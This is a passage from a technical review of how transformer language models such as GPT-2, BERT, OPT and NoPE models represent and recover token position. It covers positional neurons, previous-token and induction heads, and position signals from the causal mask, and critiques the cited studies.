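A test with blurred position vectors indicates that GPT-2 relies on recomputed position. If we replace the input position vectors in each block of ten positions with their average, so that positions 21 to 30 all receive the same vector, GPT-2's predictions hardly change, even on prompts where it must copy words in the right order. They start to get worse only when the blocks reach 50 to 100 positions. The finer position information must therefore come from somewhere else, and the causal mask can supply it.

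If a head in an early layer spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, its output can differ between positions that received identical vectors at the input. Suppose positions 1–10 share the vector $a$, positions 11–20 share $b$, and positions 21–30 share $c$. At position 25, the head averages these vectors in the proportions 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. At position 26, where the average includes one more token, the proportions are 0.385, 0.385 and 0.231. GPT-2 small has early heads that attend roughly evenly, and they probably produce the new helix. The averages change more slowly further into the text, so this mechanism alone gives less precise information about late positions.

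Song and Zhong also argue that the input surviving in the stream doesn't fully explain why the spiral persists. On a sequence of random tokens, GPT-2's stream vectors grow to about 11 times their initial length after one layer and about 110 times by the end, and their cosine similarity with the input is close to zero in every later layer. This evidence is limited because it concerns the whole stream vector. If the first layer added the same large vector at every position, it would produce both results without changing the position part. Stronger evidence is that the principal components of the mean position vectors grow much larger from layer to layer, whereas the input vectors' contribution to a plain sum stays the same size, so later layers must be adding position information of their own.

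### The double helix in a translation model

The helix also appears in a model whose input position vectors do not form one. In *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer*, Lu and Guo (2023) trained a small transformer with sinusoidal vectors to translate Portuguese into English, using about 52,000 sentence pairs. The model has four encoder layers, four decoder layers and a stream with 128 coordinates.

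Principal component analysis of the first 80 input vectors gives an arch, with the variance spread over many components. Lu and Guo then averaged the encoder's output at each position over 1,000 random sentences and analysed this "average sentence" in the same way. Three components now dominated, and the positions followed a helix. They found a second helix after the decoder's second layer. By the decoder's final output, the curve again resembled the original arch.

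Lu and Guo describe this as a collapse from 128 dimensions to three, which leaves 125 free for grammar and meaning. The contrast is real but smaller than that, because the input signal never fully used its 128 coordinates. Half of its 64 sine-and-cosine pairs turn by 0.8 radians or less over 80 tokens.

The averaging is also open to question. The opening words of a sentence differ systematically from later ones, and only long sentences have a token at position 60, so grammar and meaning may not cancel out across sentences as Lu and Guo assume. Three components also dominate in random walks, so their dominance does not establish a helix. Lu and Guo report no frequencies for the components and did not test whether the model uses the curve. The study does add a case outside GPT-2's design. The model's encoder has no causal mask and its position vectors come from a formula, so a low-dimensional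 position curve requires neither a mask nor learned vectors.

### Neurons that respond to position

A feedforward part computes one number per neuron, then adds to the stream a fixed vector for each neuron, multiplied by that neuron's number. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activity depends on position. They chose Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, because an OPT neuron outputs exactly zero unless its input is positive, so it is always either on or off.

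Let $f_t$ be the fraction of texts in which a neuron is on at position $t$, and $f$ its average over all $T$ positions. The mutual information between the neuron and position is

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right].$$

The mutual information between a token's position and a neuron's on/off state is zero if the neuron is on equally often at every position. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for a neuron that is always on in the first half of every text and always off in the second. Voita and colleagues measured this on texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code, and selected neurons with a value above 0.05. That threshold is lenient, because a neuron that is on for two thirds of the tokens in the first half and one third in the second scores 0.057, even though the content still decides whether it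 is on at each position.

The pattern of a neuron's activity across positions therefore matters more than its score. The strongest positional neurons are active at certain positions in all three kinds of text and inactive at the others. Some switch once, at a particular position, while others, which Voita and colleagues call oscillatory, switch on and off repeatedly. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten strongly oscillatory neurons have similar patterns shifted along the text, and all ten are needed to cover every position.

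A neuron could respond to a token's position regardless of which token it is. Leaving aside layer normalisation and the output of attention, its input is $w^\top(x + p_m) + b$, where $x$ is the token embedding, $p_m$ the position vector, and $w$ and $b$ the neuron's learned weights. If $w$ lies in the space spanned by the position vectors, and that space is perpendicular to the token embeddings, then $w^\top x = 0$ and the input depends only on position. On a helix with 400 tokens per turn, a neuron might receive $\cos(\omega m) - 0.5$, which is positive, turning the neuron on, for about 133 tokens in every 400. A neuron whose $w$ points along the helix's axis would switch on once and stay on. OPT's position vectors are less regular than GPT-2's, so this example illustrates the principle and does not describe a measured circuit.

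Oscillatory neurons are the most common kind of position neuron in OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. The 66-billion-parameter model relies mostly on neurons that are reliably on or off over some range of positions but depend on content elsewhere. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models use absolute position less. That may be right, but a large model could also spread position over many neurons, each only slightly sensitive to it, and a test of single neurons would miss this.

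Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on OpenWebText and examined versions trained for 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. All three had strong position neurons, but only the one trained longest had oscillatory ones. Across the OPT models, the number of position neurons rises and falls twice, once in the first third of the layers and again, with weaker patterns, in the rest.

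GPT-2 also has position neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random weights. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in one copy had a close counterpart in the others, as measured by the correlation of their activity over 100 million tokens. Using Voita's mutual-information test, the team found neurons with various position patterns, concentrated in the first three layers. Such neurons are probably a small minority, since GPT-2 small's first feedforward part as a whole hardly responds to position.

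Gurnee and colleagues find the presence of position neurons in GPT-2 puzzling. GPT-2 can learn any vector for each position, so training could have put a position neuron's output directly into the table of position vectors, without the neuron's variability. One possible reason for the neurons is that the first attention layer reads everything in the table, whereas a neuron adds its signal only after that layer has run. No experiment has tested this.

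The evidence that models need position neurons is indirect. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that zeroing the outputs of universal neurons changed predictions far more than zeroing those of non-universal neurons, especially in early layers. Position neurons are concentrated in early layers, but the experiment did not zero them separately.

### Position features in sparse autoencoders

Position information can also be found with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the features that are active most often at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found the same top two across autoencoders trained in different ways. One, active on about 40% of tokens, grows stronger later in the text. The other, active on about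 35%, grows stronger toward the beginning, except at the first position. The third marks the first token, with a typical value between 14.6 and 14.8 there and much smaller, apparently meaningless values elsewhere.

These features are consistent with the finding that position dominates the strongest direction of GPT-2's residual stream at this depth. They are also coarse, because a feature that rises gradually through the text distinguishes early tokens from late ones but barely separates position 500 from position 501.

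The number of position features an autoencoder finds depends on how it is trained. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two kinds of autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The first learns only to reproduce the residual stream at that layer, while the second also learns to preserve the stream's effect on later layers. On a map that places similar features near each other, one region consists mostly of features for late positions. It contains 91 features from the first autoencoder and 18 from the second. If this difference holds across the whole map, much of the position signal at layer 6 does not affect later computation. But the comparison covers only one region, and the second autoencoder may have position features elsewhere.

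### What averaging hides

A mean position vector contains only what texts have in common at a given position. Suppose one coordinate of the stream runs $-1, 0, 1$ over three positions in stories and $1, 0, -1$ in computer code. Within either kind of text, the coordinate gives the position exactly. If half of the texts are stories and half are code, the average across texts is zero at every position, and the average across the three positions is zero in each text. Subtracting these averages therefore leaves the whole signal in the remainder.

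Signals of this sort are plausible because many useful positions are relative to something in the text. For example, a model may track the number of tokens since the last full stop or line break. At the 300th token, some texts are at the start of a sentence and others are in the middle, and the same is true at the 310th, so the average count is nearly the same at every position. The mutual-information test for neurons would also miss this signal, since it too pools all texts by absolute position. Inputs that repeat a single token would not reveal it either, because they contain no sentences. To find such a signal, a researcher would have to align texts by their sentence starts before averaging, or compute separate means for different kinds of text.

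Labels can also blur the distinction between position in a sentence and position in the text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one feature as active on the first tokens of sentences and classes it as positional. The feature responds to many different tokens, but only within a narrow range of absolute positions. Sentences start throughout a long text, so a feature that detected sentence starts would be active at widely scattered positions. The narrow range suggests that this feature mostly detects the start of the text.

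Averages over texts can also contain a trend that isn't a position code. As a head attends to more tokens, its output becomes an average over a larger sample and varies less from text to text. In Llama, averaging over texts gives a long tail of early positions that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry* does not establish whether this shape comes from RoPE or from attention outputs becoming more stable as the text grows longer.

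## Previous-token attention with added position vectors

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. GPT-2 small has several. The early ones seem to give higher scores to later tokens but a low score to the current token, and the causal mask removes all tokens after the current one. A head in layer 4 then combines their outputs into a much cleaner previous-token pattern.

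### What previous-token heads are for

In the phrase "ninja turtle", the residual stream at "turtle" initially contains no information about "ninja". A previous-token head copies information about "ninja" one position forward, so later layers can treat "turtle" as a token that follows "ninja".

Induction heads depend on this copying. Given a text of the form A B ... A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that B comes next. This lets a model continue a string it has seen once, even a meaningless one.

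*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how a model with two attention layers processes the sequence A, B, ..., A. In the first layer, the head at B forms its query from B's position vector and compares it with the position vectors of earlier tokens. The query matches the position just before B, which holds A, so the head copies A's embedding into the residual stream at B. In the second layer, the induction head at the second A forms its query from A's embedding. The key at B now contains the copied A, so the head attends to B and outputs B's identity.

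After the copying, the stream at B holds information about both A and B, and the induction head must distinguish a token that is A from a token that follows A. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the previous-token head's weights make this possible by turning A's embedding $w_E(A)$ into a different vector, $w_1(A) = W_O W_V\, w_E(A)$, where $W_O$ maps the head's output back into the stream. The induction head compares its query with $w_1(A)$, not $w_E(A)$.

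*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that one layer is not enough for this, because B and the second A share no information at the start. The paper trains a model with two single-head attention layers on synthetic pairs of items and labels. It leaves out the feedforward parts, which are neither necessary nor useful for the task.

An induction head can also work without a previous-token head. A first-layer head at the second A can attend to the first A, because the tokens match, and copy its position vector. The induction head then uses that position to attend to the token right after the first A. Both methods need precise position information, but a model that copies strings well doesn't necessarily have previous-token heads.

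To test induction in GPT-2 small, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Grammar and meaning cannot help with such a text, so the repetition is the only clue. In the second half, an induction head attends 99 places back, to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. (A head that attended 99 places back in every text would look the same, so it is worth varying the length of the string.)

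### Positional heads in BERT

Researchers first noticed heads of this kind by looking at attention weights. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues averaged the weights of all 144 heads in BERT-base over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half of their attention to the previous token. Five others, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, gave more than half to the next token, which is possible because BERT has no causal mask. Most heads gave little attention to the current token.

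Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *EXBERT*, called these positional heads. They took one such head's output at the word "of" and searched *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 most similar outputs. In all 50 cases, the head attended most to the following word. Because the search was based on a single preposition, this result doesn't show how the head behaves on other words. The search also found many cases where the following word was a possessive such as "his" or "her". A positional head selects a token by its position but still copies that token's content.

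Positional heads can also look like grammatical ones, because related words are often next to each other. When Clark and colleagues looked for heads that link a noun to another noun modifying it, the best head was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 70.2% for always choosing the next word.

### The previous-token heads of GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, the clearest previous-token head is L4H11, which means head 11 in layer 4, with both numbers counted from 0. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how much each head's attention changes from text to text:

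$$V = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{m}\sum_{n \le m} \left|\alpha_{m,n}(x) - \bar\alpha_{m,n}\right|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{m}\sum_{n \le m} \alpha_{m,n}(x)} .$$

Here $\alpha_{m,n}(x)$ is the attention weight in text $x$, and $\bar\alpha_{m,n}$ is its mean over texts. A head that attends to the same positions regardless of the words has a value of 0, and the maximum is 1. L4H11 had the lowest value of all 144 heads, 0.004. The measurement used the first ten tokens of sentences from Wikipedia and left out attention to the first token, which receives an average of 57% of all attention in GPT-2 small.

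Another measurement from the same study supports this. Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention links grammatically related words, and L4H11 scored highest, at 0.42. In their texts, 42% of neighbouring tokens are related in this way, so a head that attended only to the previous token would also score 0.42.

A later analysis averaged each head's attention weights at every distance and compared the previous token with the runner-up, the distance with the next-highest average. By the loosest standard, that the previous token comes first, 69 of the 144 heads qualify. These are the ones whose raw scores, before the mask and the softmax, it describes:

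| Head | Runner-up's weight relative to the previous token's | Raw scores near the current token |
|---|---|---|
| L1H0 | 0.47 | lowered at the current token |
| L2H2 | 0.33 | lowered at the current token |
| L2H4 | 0.46 | lowered at the current token |
| L3H2 | 0.52 | lowered at the current token |
| L3H3 | 0.33 | lowered at the current token |
| L3H7 | 0.50 | lowered at the current token |
| L4H11 | 0.01 | raised at the previous token |

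The ratio in the table supports only the claim that L4H11 gives the previous token about 100 times as much attention as any other distance, though the usual summary is that it gives 100 times as much as all other tokens combined. If 50 other distances each received 1% of the previous token's weight, together they would receive half of it. Averaging by distance also obscures attention to the first token, which is at a different distance from every query. Vig and Belinkov's 0.42 suggests that L4H11 gives little attention to other tokens, at least in single sentences and apart from the first token.

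### Where the early heads get their position signal

In GPT-2 small, blurring the input vectors in blocks of ten barely changes the model's predictions or the attention patterns of the previous-token heads L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11. These heads therefore cannot be comparing input vectors directly. Previous-token heads in the two-layer models use the more obvious design, matching the current position vector to the one before it.

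The early heads instead use the position signal that the first layers recompute. The evidence is that L2H2's attention pattern does break down when this signal is averaged in blocks of ten positions just before it enters the head.

Two heads in layer 0, L0H4 and L0H7, may help start the recomputed signal. Their attention patterns change noticeably when the input vectors are blurred, while most heads in the model keep theirs. This observation comes from a quick inspection of plots, and nobody has traced how either head contributes to the later signal.

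### Scoring later tokens higher

Suppose the position part of the stream lies on a circle of radius 1 and completes one turn every 500 positions, a number chosen only for illustration. Each step then rotates it by $\omega = 2\pi/500 \approx 0.0126$ radians. A constant radius is a fair simplification, given Gibson's measurements of GPT-2's input vectors.

To attend to position $p$, a head could use a query that points at $p$. The score of position $n$ is then $\cos(\omega(n-p))$, which peaks at the right place. But a cosine is nearly flat at its peak, so the neighbours of $p$ score almost as high:

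$$1 - \cos\omega \approx \frac{\omega^2}{2} \approx 0.00008 .$$

GPT-2's early heads appear to use a query that is tangent to the curve, pointing along it in the direction of later tokens. On the circle, a tangent query at the current position $m$ gives position $n$ a score of $\sin(\omega(n-m))$. Sine is steepest where its angle is zero, so neighbouring positions near $m$ differ by

$$\sin\omega \approx \omega \approx 0.0126 ,$$

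about 160 times as much as with the query that points at its target.

Rotating a position vector by a quarter turn gives the tangent direction, and a head can learn this rotation as it can any other fixed shift along the text. Here, the rotation shifts the vector to the position 125 places ahead, which the causal mask hides. Among nearby visible tokens, the score rises steadily toward the current one.

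The gaps between neighbours must be large enough for the softmax to act on. If the query has scale $s$ (including the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$), the score of each token exceeds that of the token before it by about $0.0126\,s$, and the ratio of their attention weights is $e^{-0.0126\,s}$. For each earlier token to receive a third of the weight of the next,

$$0.0126\, s = \ln 3 \approx 1.10, \qquad s \approx 87 .$$

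This matches the runner-up ratio of 0.33 in L3H3. If the current token gets no weight, the weights of the earlier tokens are proportional to $1, \tfrac13, \tfrac19, \dots$, so the previous token gets two thirds of the total. The ratio measured in L3H3 compares only the two distances that get the most attention, so the weights may not keep falling by the same factor further back.

A query that points at its target would need a scale of about 13,900 to separate the target from its neighbours as well as the tangent query does. A larger scale also amplifies interference from other information in the stream, which leaks into the position directions. If this interference shifts a token's score by 0.001 before scaling, the shift becomes 14 with the pointing query, far more than the intended difference of 1.1, but only 0.09 with the tangent query.

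The circle fails in long texts. The score $\sin(\omega(n-m))$ falls only for the first 125 tokens back, then rises to its maximum at 375 tokens back, so a head with this score would attend to a token far back instead of the previous one. A helix can avoid this because the query can also favour positions further along the axis. In the example, an extra rise of about $0.003\,s$ per token would keep the score of every distant token below that of the previous one. The reported rise in L2H2's scores is among nearby tokens, so how the real head scores distant tokens is still an open question.

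### Suppressing the current token

A score that rises toward later tokens favours the current token over the previous one, since the mask leaves the current token visible. The early heads correct for this by lowering the score of any token whose embedding matches that of the current one. A simple score with both parts is

$$a_{m,n} = s\,\sin\big(\omega(n-m)\big) - c\; x_m^\top x_n ,$$

where $x_m$ and $x_n$ are now token embeddings without position, and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. If embeddings have length 1 and different words are perpendicular, the second term is $-c$ for the current token and 0 for any other word.

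With $s = 87$ and $c = 5$, and ignoring distant tokens, the attention weights are:

| Token | Rising score only | With suppression | With suppression, previous word identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Previous | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Two back | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| All earlier | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

The last column gives a prediction that distinguishes this mechanism from one based purely on position. Suppression works by matching words, so in "very very" it should also reduce attention to the previous token. Consistent with this, L4H11's attention pattern in GPT-2 small is visibly disturbed where a token directly repeats the one before it, presumably because the early heads it depends on fail there. Adjacent repeats are rare in ordinary prose, which may be why Vig and Belinkov's measure shows almost no dependence on content.

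These heads therefore select a position partly by comparing content. If removing the position part of the stream stopped an early head from attending to the previous token, that would not show that position alone produced the pattern.

### How one later head sharpens the pattern

L4H11's raw scores have a narrow peak at the previous token and no dip at the current token. A peak this narrow is hard to produce from a smooth helix, because neighbouring positions have nearly the same vector. It more likely comes from information that earlier heads have already copied.

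At "turtle", the early heads have added a mixture of information to the stream, mostly from "ninja" and some from the tokens before it. L4H11 can turn that mixture into a query and compare it with each earlier token. If the mixture contains "ninja" with a weight of 0.66 and the token before it with 0.22, as in the table above, and each token's score is its weight times a query scale of 10.5, the scores differ by 4.6. The softmax then gives "ninja" about 100 times as much attention as the other token, although its weight in the mixture was only three times as large. Because six early heads contribute, errors that differ between heads would also partly cancel.

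Two experiments support the idea that L4H11 aggregates earlier signals. In one, averaging the recomputed position signal in blocks of ten just before L4H11 did little harm, but doing the same before L2H2 did a lot of harm. So L4H11 doesn't need fine position information of its own.

The other experiment stopped every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, while leaving the input position vectors intact. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, which shows that the head relies on something that attention moved in those layers. It doesn't show what was moved, because the intervention blocked both the early previous-token heads and the heads that spread their attention evenly, which help to recompute position. Blocking only the six early previous-token heads would be more informative.

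The experiments also do not establish whether L4H11 matches the identity of the copied token, its position, or both. If it matched identity alone, it would often attend to the wrong token, because a common word such as "the" may occur dozens of times in a text. Even a coarse position signal would help distinguish the nearest occurrence from the others.

### Moving a prediction from "turtle" to "pirate"

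If induction heads rely on L4H11, changing where it attends should change what the model copies. The test prompt contained about a dozen requests to repeat a string exactly, each followed by the correct reply. The last string was "ninja turtle pirate", and its reply broke off after "ninja". GPT-2 small gave "turtle" a 99% probability as the next word.

The intervention edited L4H11's attention in the original string so that "pirate", rather than "turtle", received the information that its previous token was "ninja". It also doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%. An induction head that attends to the token after "ninja" would produce this error, so the result is stronger evidence than an attention pattern alone.

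Without the doubling, the edit made little difference. Later heads probably also use the outputs of the early previous-token heads, which still marked "turtle" as the token after "ninja". The doubled signal probably outweighed those outputs. L4H11 can therefore affect what the model copies, but the model doesn't depend on it alone. Doubling a head's output may also push the residual stream outside its normal range. A control that doubled the output without editing the attention would show how much of the drop in "turtle" comes from the doubling.

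The account of how these heads work comes from a forum post about one small model and a few prompts, and some of its evidence is plots judged by eye. Vig and Belinkov independently identified L4H11 as a previous-token head, but the tangent query and the suppression of the current token appear to have no published replication, in GPT-2 small or in the larger GPT-2 models. A replication could measure both terms of the score directly by multiplying the recomputed position vectors and the token embeddings by each head's query and key matrices.

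### Why BERT needs another method

GPT-2's mechanism depends on the causal mask. Without it, a tangent query would favour tokens far ahead of the current one. In the circle example, a head at position 50 of a 128-token passage would give its highest scores to the end of the passage, and suppressing the current token would not prevent this. BERT has no causal mask, so its previous-token heads must work in some other way.

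BERT's attention heads can distinguish past tokens from future ones. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) found that heads in BERT's first layers draw more on past than on future tokens, and that three heads in layer 2 give future tokens a negligible share of their attention. German and Arabic versions of BERT also favour past tokens in their first layers, then future tokens in later layers.

A query that points at its target becomes practical if the position vectors turn fast enough. In ALBERT-base v2, which also has no mask, the fastest of the strong frequencies makes one turn every 10.4 tokens (49 turns over 512 positions). Its angle per token is 0.60 radians, so the target and its neighbours differ by

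$$1 - \cos(0.60) \approx 0.175 ,$$

over 2,000 times the difference on the circle with 500 positions per turn. A scale of about 6 would then give each neighbour a third of the target's weight. Tokens about ten places away would score nearly as high as the target, but ALBERT's slower frequencies can separate those. At 15 turns over 512 positions, a token ten places from the target is more than a quarter of a turn away and contributes a negative score.

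The scores in ALBERT have the shape that this method would produce. Wennberg and Henter replaced every word embedding in the first layer's score formula with the average embedding, which leaves only the average effect of position. For several heads, the resulting scores peak a short distance from the current token and have nearly the same shape wherever that token is in the text. Some heads favour the previous token, some the next, and others several tokens on either side. A tangent query would instead produce a slope through the current position.

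This doesn't settle how BERT's heads work, because the curves come only from ALBERT's first layer. Two of the four previous-token heads that Clark and colleagues found in BERT are in layers 7 and 8, and those two heads could be combining signals from earlier heads, as L4H11 does. Removing the fast frequencies from BERT's position vectors would be a direct test. If the heads point at the previous token's position, their attention should spread to neighbouring tokens on both sides of it.

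## Position learned from the causal mask alone

GPT-2 can recover fine position information from the causal mask after an experimenter blurs its position vectors. A NoPE model has no position vectors, so the mask is its only source of position information. Such models predict text almost as well as models with position vectors, and a probe can read absolute position from their middle layers. Researchers have described three ways attention to earlier tokens can carry position, but experiments haven't yet established which of them trained language models use.

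### Language models without position encodings

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of four sizes on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. They compared NoPE with learned vectors, sinusoidal vectors and ALiBi, which subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens. These are the perplexities on held-out text (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better):

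| Parameters | NoPE | Learned vectors | Sinusoidal vectors | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350M | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760M | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3B | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, NoPE's perplexity is only 0.05 higher than with learned vectors and 0.59 higher than with ALiBi. In the smallest model, the gap with ALiBi was 2.21. On Wikipedia articles, a 247-million-parameter NoPE model reached a perplexity of 20.97, compared with 20.42 for learned vectors and 19.71 for ALiBi. These gaps are small, but NoPE came last in every comparison, so an explicit position signal seems to help a little.

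Haviv and colleagues looked for position information in the 1.3-billion-parameter models by training a small two-layer network, or probe, on each layer's output to predict which of 1,024 positions a token occupied. At the start of the NoPE model, the probe did no better than chance. Position information was clear within four layers, and by the middle layers the probe was about as accurate as on the model with learned vectors. The paper plots the average errors but doesn't list them. Always guessing the middle position would give an average error of 256 places. The probe was most accurate early in the text, and it lost accuracy in the last layers of all the models.

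A second experiment shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen point and measured how well a NoPE model predicted the next token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11, which corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 60,000. The model therefore depends heavily on word order. The result doesn't show that it uses the absolute positions the probe found, because shuffling would also disrupt a model that tracked only the order of the tokens.

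Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. They tested this with a model that, like BERT, has no causal mask and fills in hidden words. Its perplexity was 147 without position encodings and about 4 with each of the three encodings.

### Counting with a marked first token

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that one layer is enough to compute position exactly. Their construction reserves three coordinates of the residual stream. The first is 1 for every token, the second is 1 only for the BOS token at the start of the text, and the third starts at 0. A head computes its keys from the first coordinate alone, so all keys are equal and the token at position $i$ (counting the BOS token as 1) gives each visible token a weight of $1/i$.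 The head's value is the second coordinate. Its output is therefore

$$o_i = \frac{1}{i}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{i},$$

which it writes into the third coordinate. The feedforward part can then turn $1/i$ into $i$.

The signal is exact, but the difference between neighbouring positions shrinks as the position number grows. Positions 10 and 11 give 0.1000 and 0.0909, positions 100 and 101 differ by about 0.0001, and positions 1,000 and 1,001 differ by about 0.000001. If the network stores the output in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, some neighbouring positions round to the same value from about position 180 onwards.

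A small change makes later positions easier to separate. If the BOS token's score exceeds every other score by $\ln c$, its weight becomes

$$\frac{c}{c + i - 1}.$$

With $c = 100$, the head outputs 0.5025 at position 100 and 0.5000 at position 101, a difference 25 times as large as with equal scores. Several heads with different values of $c$ could cover different parts of a long text.

Once the residual stream contains $i$, later layers can use relative position. In the second part of the proof, a head adds two components to each query and key, $(1, -i)$ for the query at position $i$ and $(n, 1)$ for the key at position $n$. Their dot product is $n - i$, so the score falls by 1 for each additional token of distance, as with an ALiBi penalty. The feedforward layer could also write other functions of position into the stream, which would allow other attention patterns.

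The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* also points out that a signal of $1/i$ is weaker than position vectors, which can differ substantially between any two neighbouring positions, however late they come.

### Averages that shrink

Position can leave a trace even if no token is marked. Suppose a head attends evenly to $i$ tokens whose values are independent, with mean 0 and variance $s^2$ in each coordinate. The variance of their average is

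$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{i}\sum_{k=1}^{i} v_k\right) = \frac{1}{i^2}\cdot i\,s^2 = \frac{s^2}{i}.$$

With $s = 1$, the coordinates of the output are typically about 1 in size at position 1, 0.1 at position 100 and 0.03 at position 1,000. They shrink because unrelated values cancel, and more of them cancel at later positions.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) derives this effect for an untrained network with random weights. Attention in such a network is nearly even because its scores are all close to zero. For a stream of 768 coordinates and weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the first attention layer's output at position $i$ has a variance of about $0.094/i$.

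Later layers can still in principle recover position after layer normalisation, even though it rescales every stream vector to the same length. The stream also contains the token's own embedding, whose variance in this network is 0.0004 at every position. The embedding accounts for 0.4% of the summed variance at position 1, 30% at position 100 and 68% at position 512, and rescaling leaves these proportions unchanged.

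The recovered position would only be approximate. Even if the 768 coordinates are independent and normally distributed, a variance estimated from them has a typical error of $\sqrt{2/768}$, or about 5%. A position estimated from a single such vector would then be off by about 5 places at position 100 and about 50 at position 1,000. Using a marked first token avoids this sampling error.

Chi and colleagues confirmed that position can be recovered from an untrained network with a probe. They fed random vectors instead of words into the frozen network and trained the probe on its outputs. The probe predicted positions in 512-token sequences better than always guessing 256, which is off by 128 on average, and its accuracy improved with the number of layers. A model without a causal mask gives every position an average over the whole text, so the variance is the same at every position. This fits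 the failure of Haviv's masked-word model.

Chi and colleagues also trained a 162-million-parameter NoPE model on web text. In its lowest layer, attention remained nearly even and the variance fell with position much as the formula predicts. Higher layers did not match the prediction. The signal is therefore still present in at least one layer after training, but the measurement doesn't show whether later layers use it.

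### Averages that resemble their neighbours

Running averages at nearby positions also have similar directions, because they share most of their tokens. Let $a_i$ be the average of the first $i$ values, and suppose the values are independent vectors of length 1 that are nearly perpendicular. For $i < j$, the two averages have $i$ values in common, so

$$a_i^\top a_j \approx i\cdot\frac{1}{i}\cdot\frac{1}{j} = \frac{1}{j}, \qquad \lVert a_i\rVert \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt i}, \qquad \cos(a_i, a_j) \approx \frac{1/j}{1/\sqrt{ij}} = \sqrt{\frac{i}{j}} .$$

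The cosine similarity between the running averages at positions $i$ and $j$, where $i < j$, is $\sqrt{i/j}$. It is 0.995 between positions 100 and 101, 0.71 between 100 and 200, and 0.5 between 100 and 400. The same formula applies to a high-dimensional random walk, because a running average is a running sum divided by $i$, and the division doesn't change its direction.

Layer normalisation makes this pattern useful to attention. The plain dot product is $1/j$ for every earlier position $i$, so a head at position $j$ that compared the averages directly would score all earlier tokens the same. Once the averages are rescaled to length 1, their dot product is $\sqrt{i/j}$, which rises toward the current token. At position 100, the dot products for adjacent tokens near the current one differ by 0.005. To give the previous token three times the weight of the one before it, the head would need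 a query scale of about 220, compared with 87 for the tangent query in the circle example for GPT-2. At position 1,000 it would need about 2,200.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) tests whether nearby tokens have more similar vectors in small NoPE models. Most of the models had six layers and 10.6 million parameters, and they learned addition, reversing a string of digits, finding a digit in a string, or working out how a string had been reordered. For each token, the paper compares pairs of earlier tokens and counts how often the nearer one has the more similar vector, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance. On the four tasks, the trained models scored 80–95% after the first layer, 96–98% after the second and 76–85% after the last. Untrained models scored at least 97% after every layer. The pattern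 disappeared when the initial weights were ten times larger than usual, which makes attention uneven.

Zuo and colleagues also compared the signals by training probes on the full vector, on its variance, or on its similarity to the vector at the last position. Probes trained on similarity predicted position most accurately in almost every layer. In trained models, variance gave less accurate predictions than the full vector from the second layer on. The comparison somewhat favours similarity, because the mask prevents a token in the middle of the text from using the vector at the last position. The model can compare the last token with earlier ones, so the result is more relevant to relative position than to how the model determines each token's absolute position.

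### Which signal trained models use

Neither Chi nor Zuo tested whether changing a signal changes the model's behaviour. Zuo and colleagues add that variance and similarity are both too imprecise to explain how models can solve position-sensitive tasks perfectly. Trained models may combine the two, use a marked token, or compute something else from the same averages.

Mean position vectors, which average over many texts, capture only some of these signals. The marked-token head writes $1/i$ along a fixed direction, so its signal would remain in the mean. The shrinking averages point in a different direction in every text, so over many texts they cancel to the same mean at every position. Averaging also removes the similarity between neighbours within one text. A NoPE model could therefore have position information even if its mean position vectors were the same at every position.

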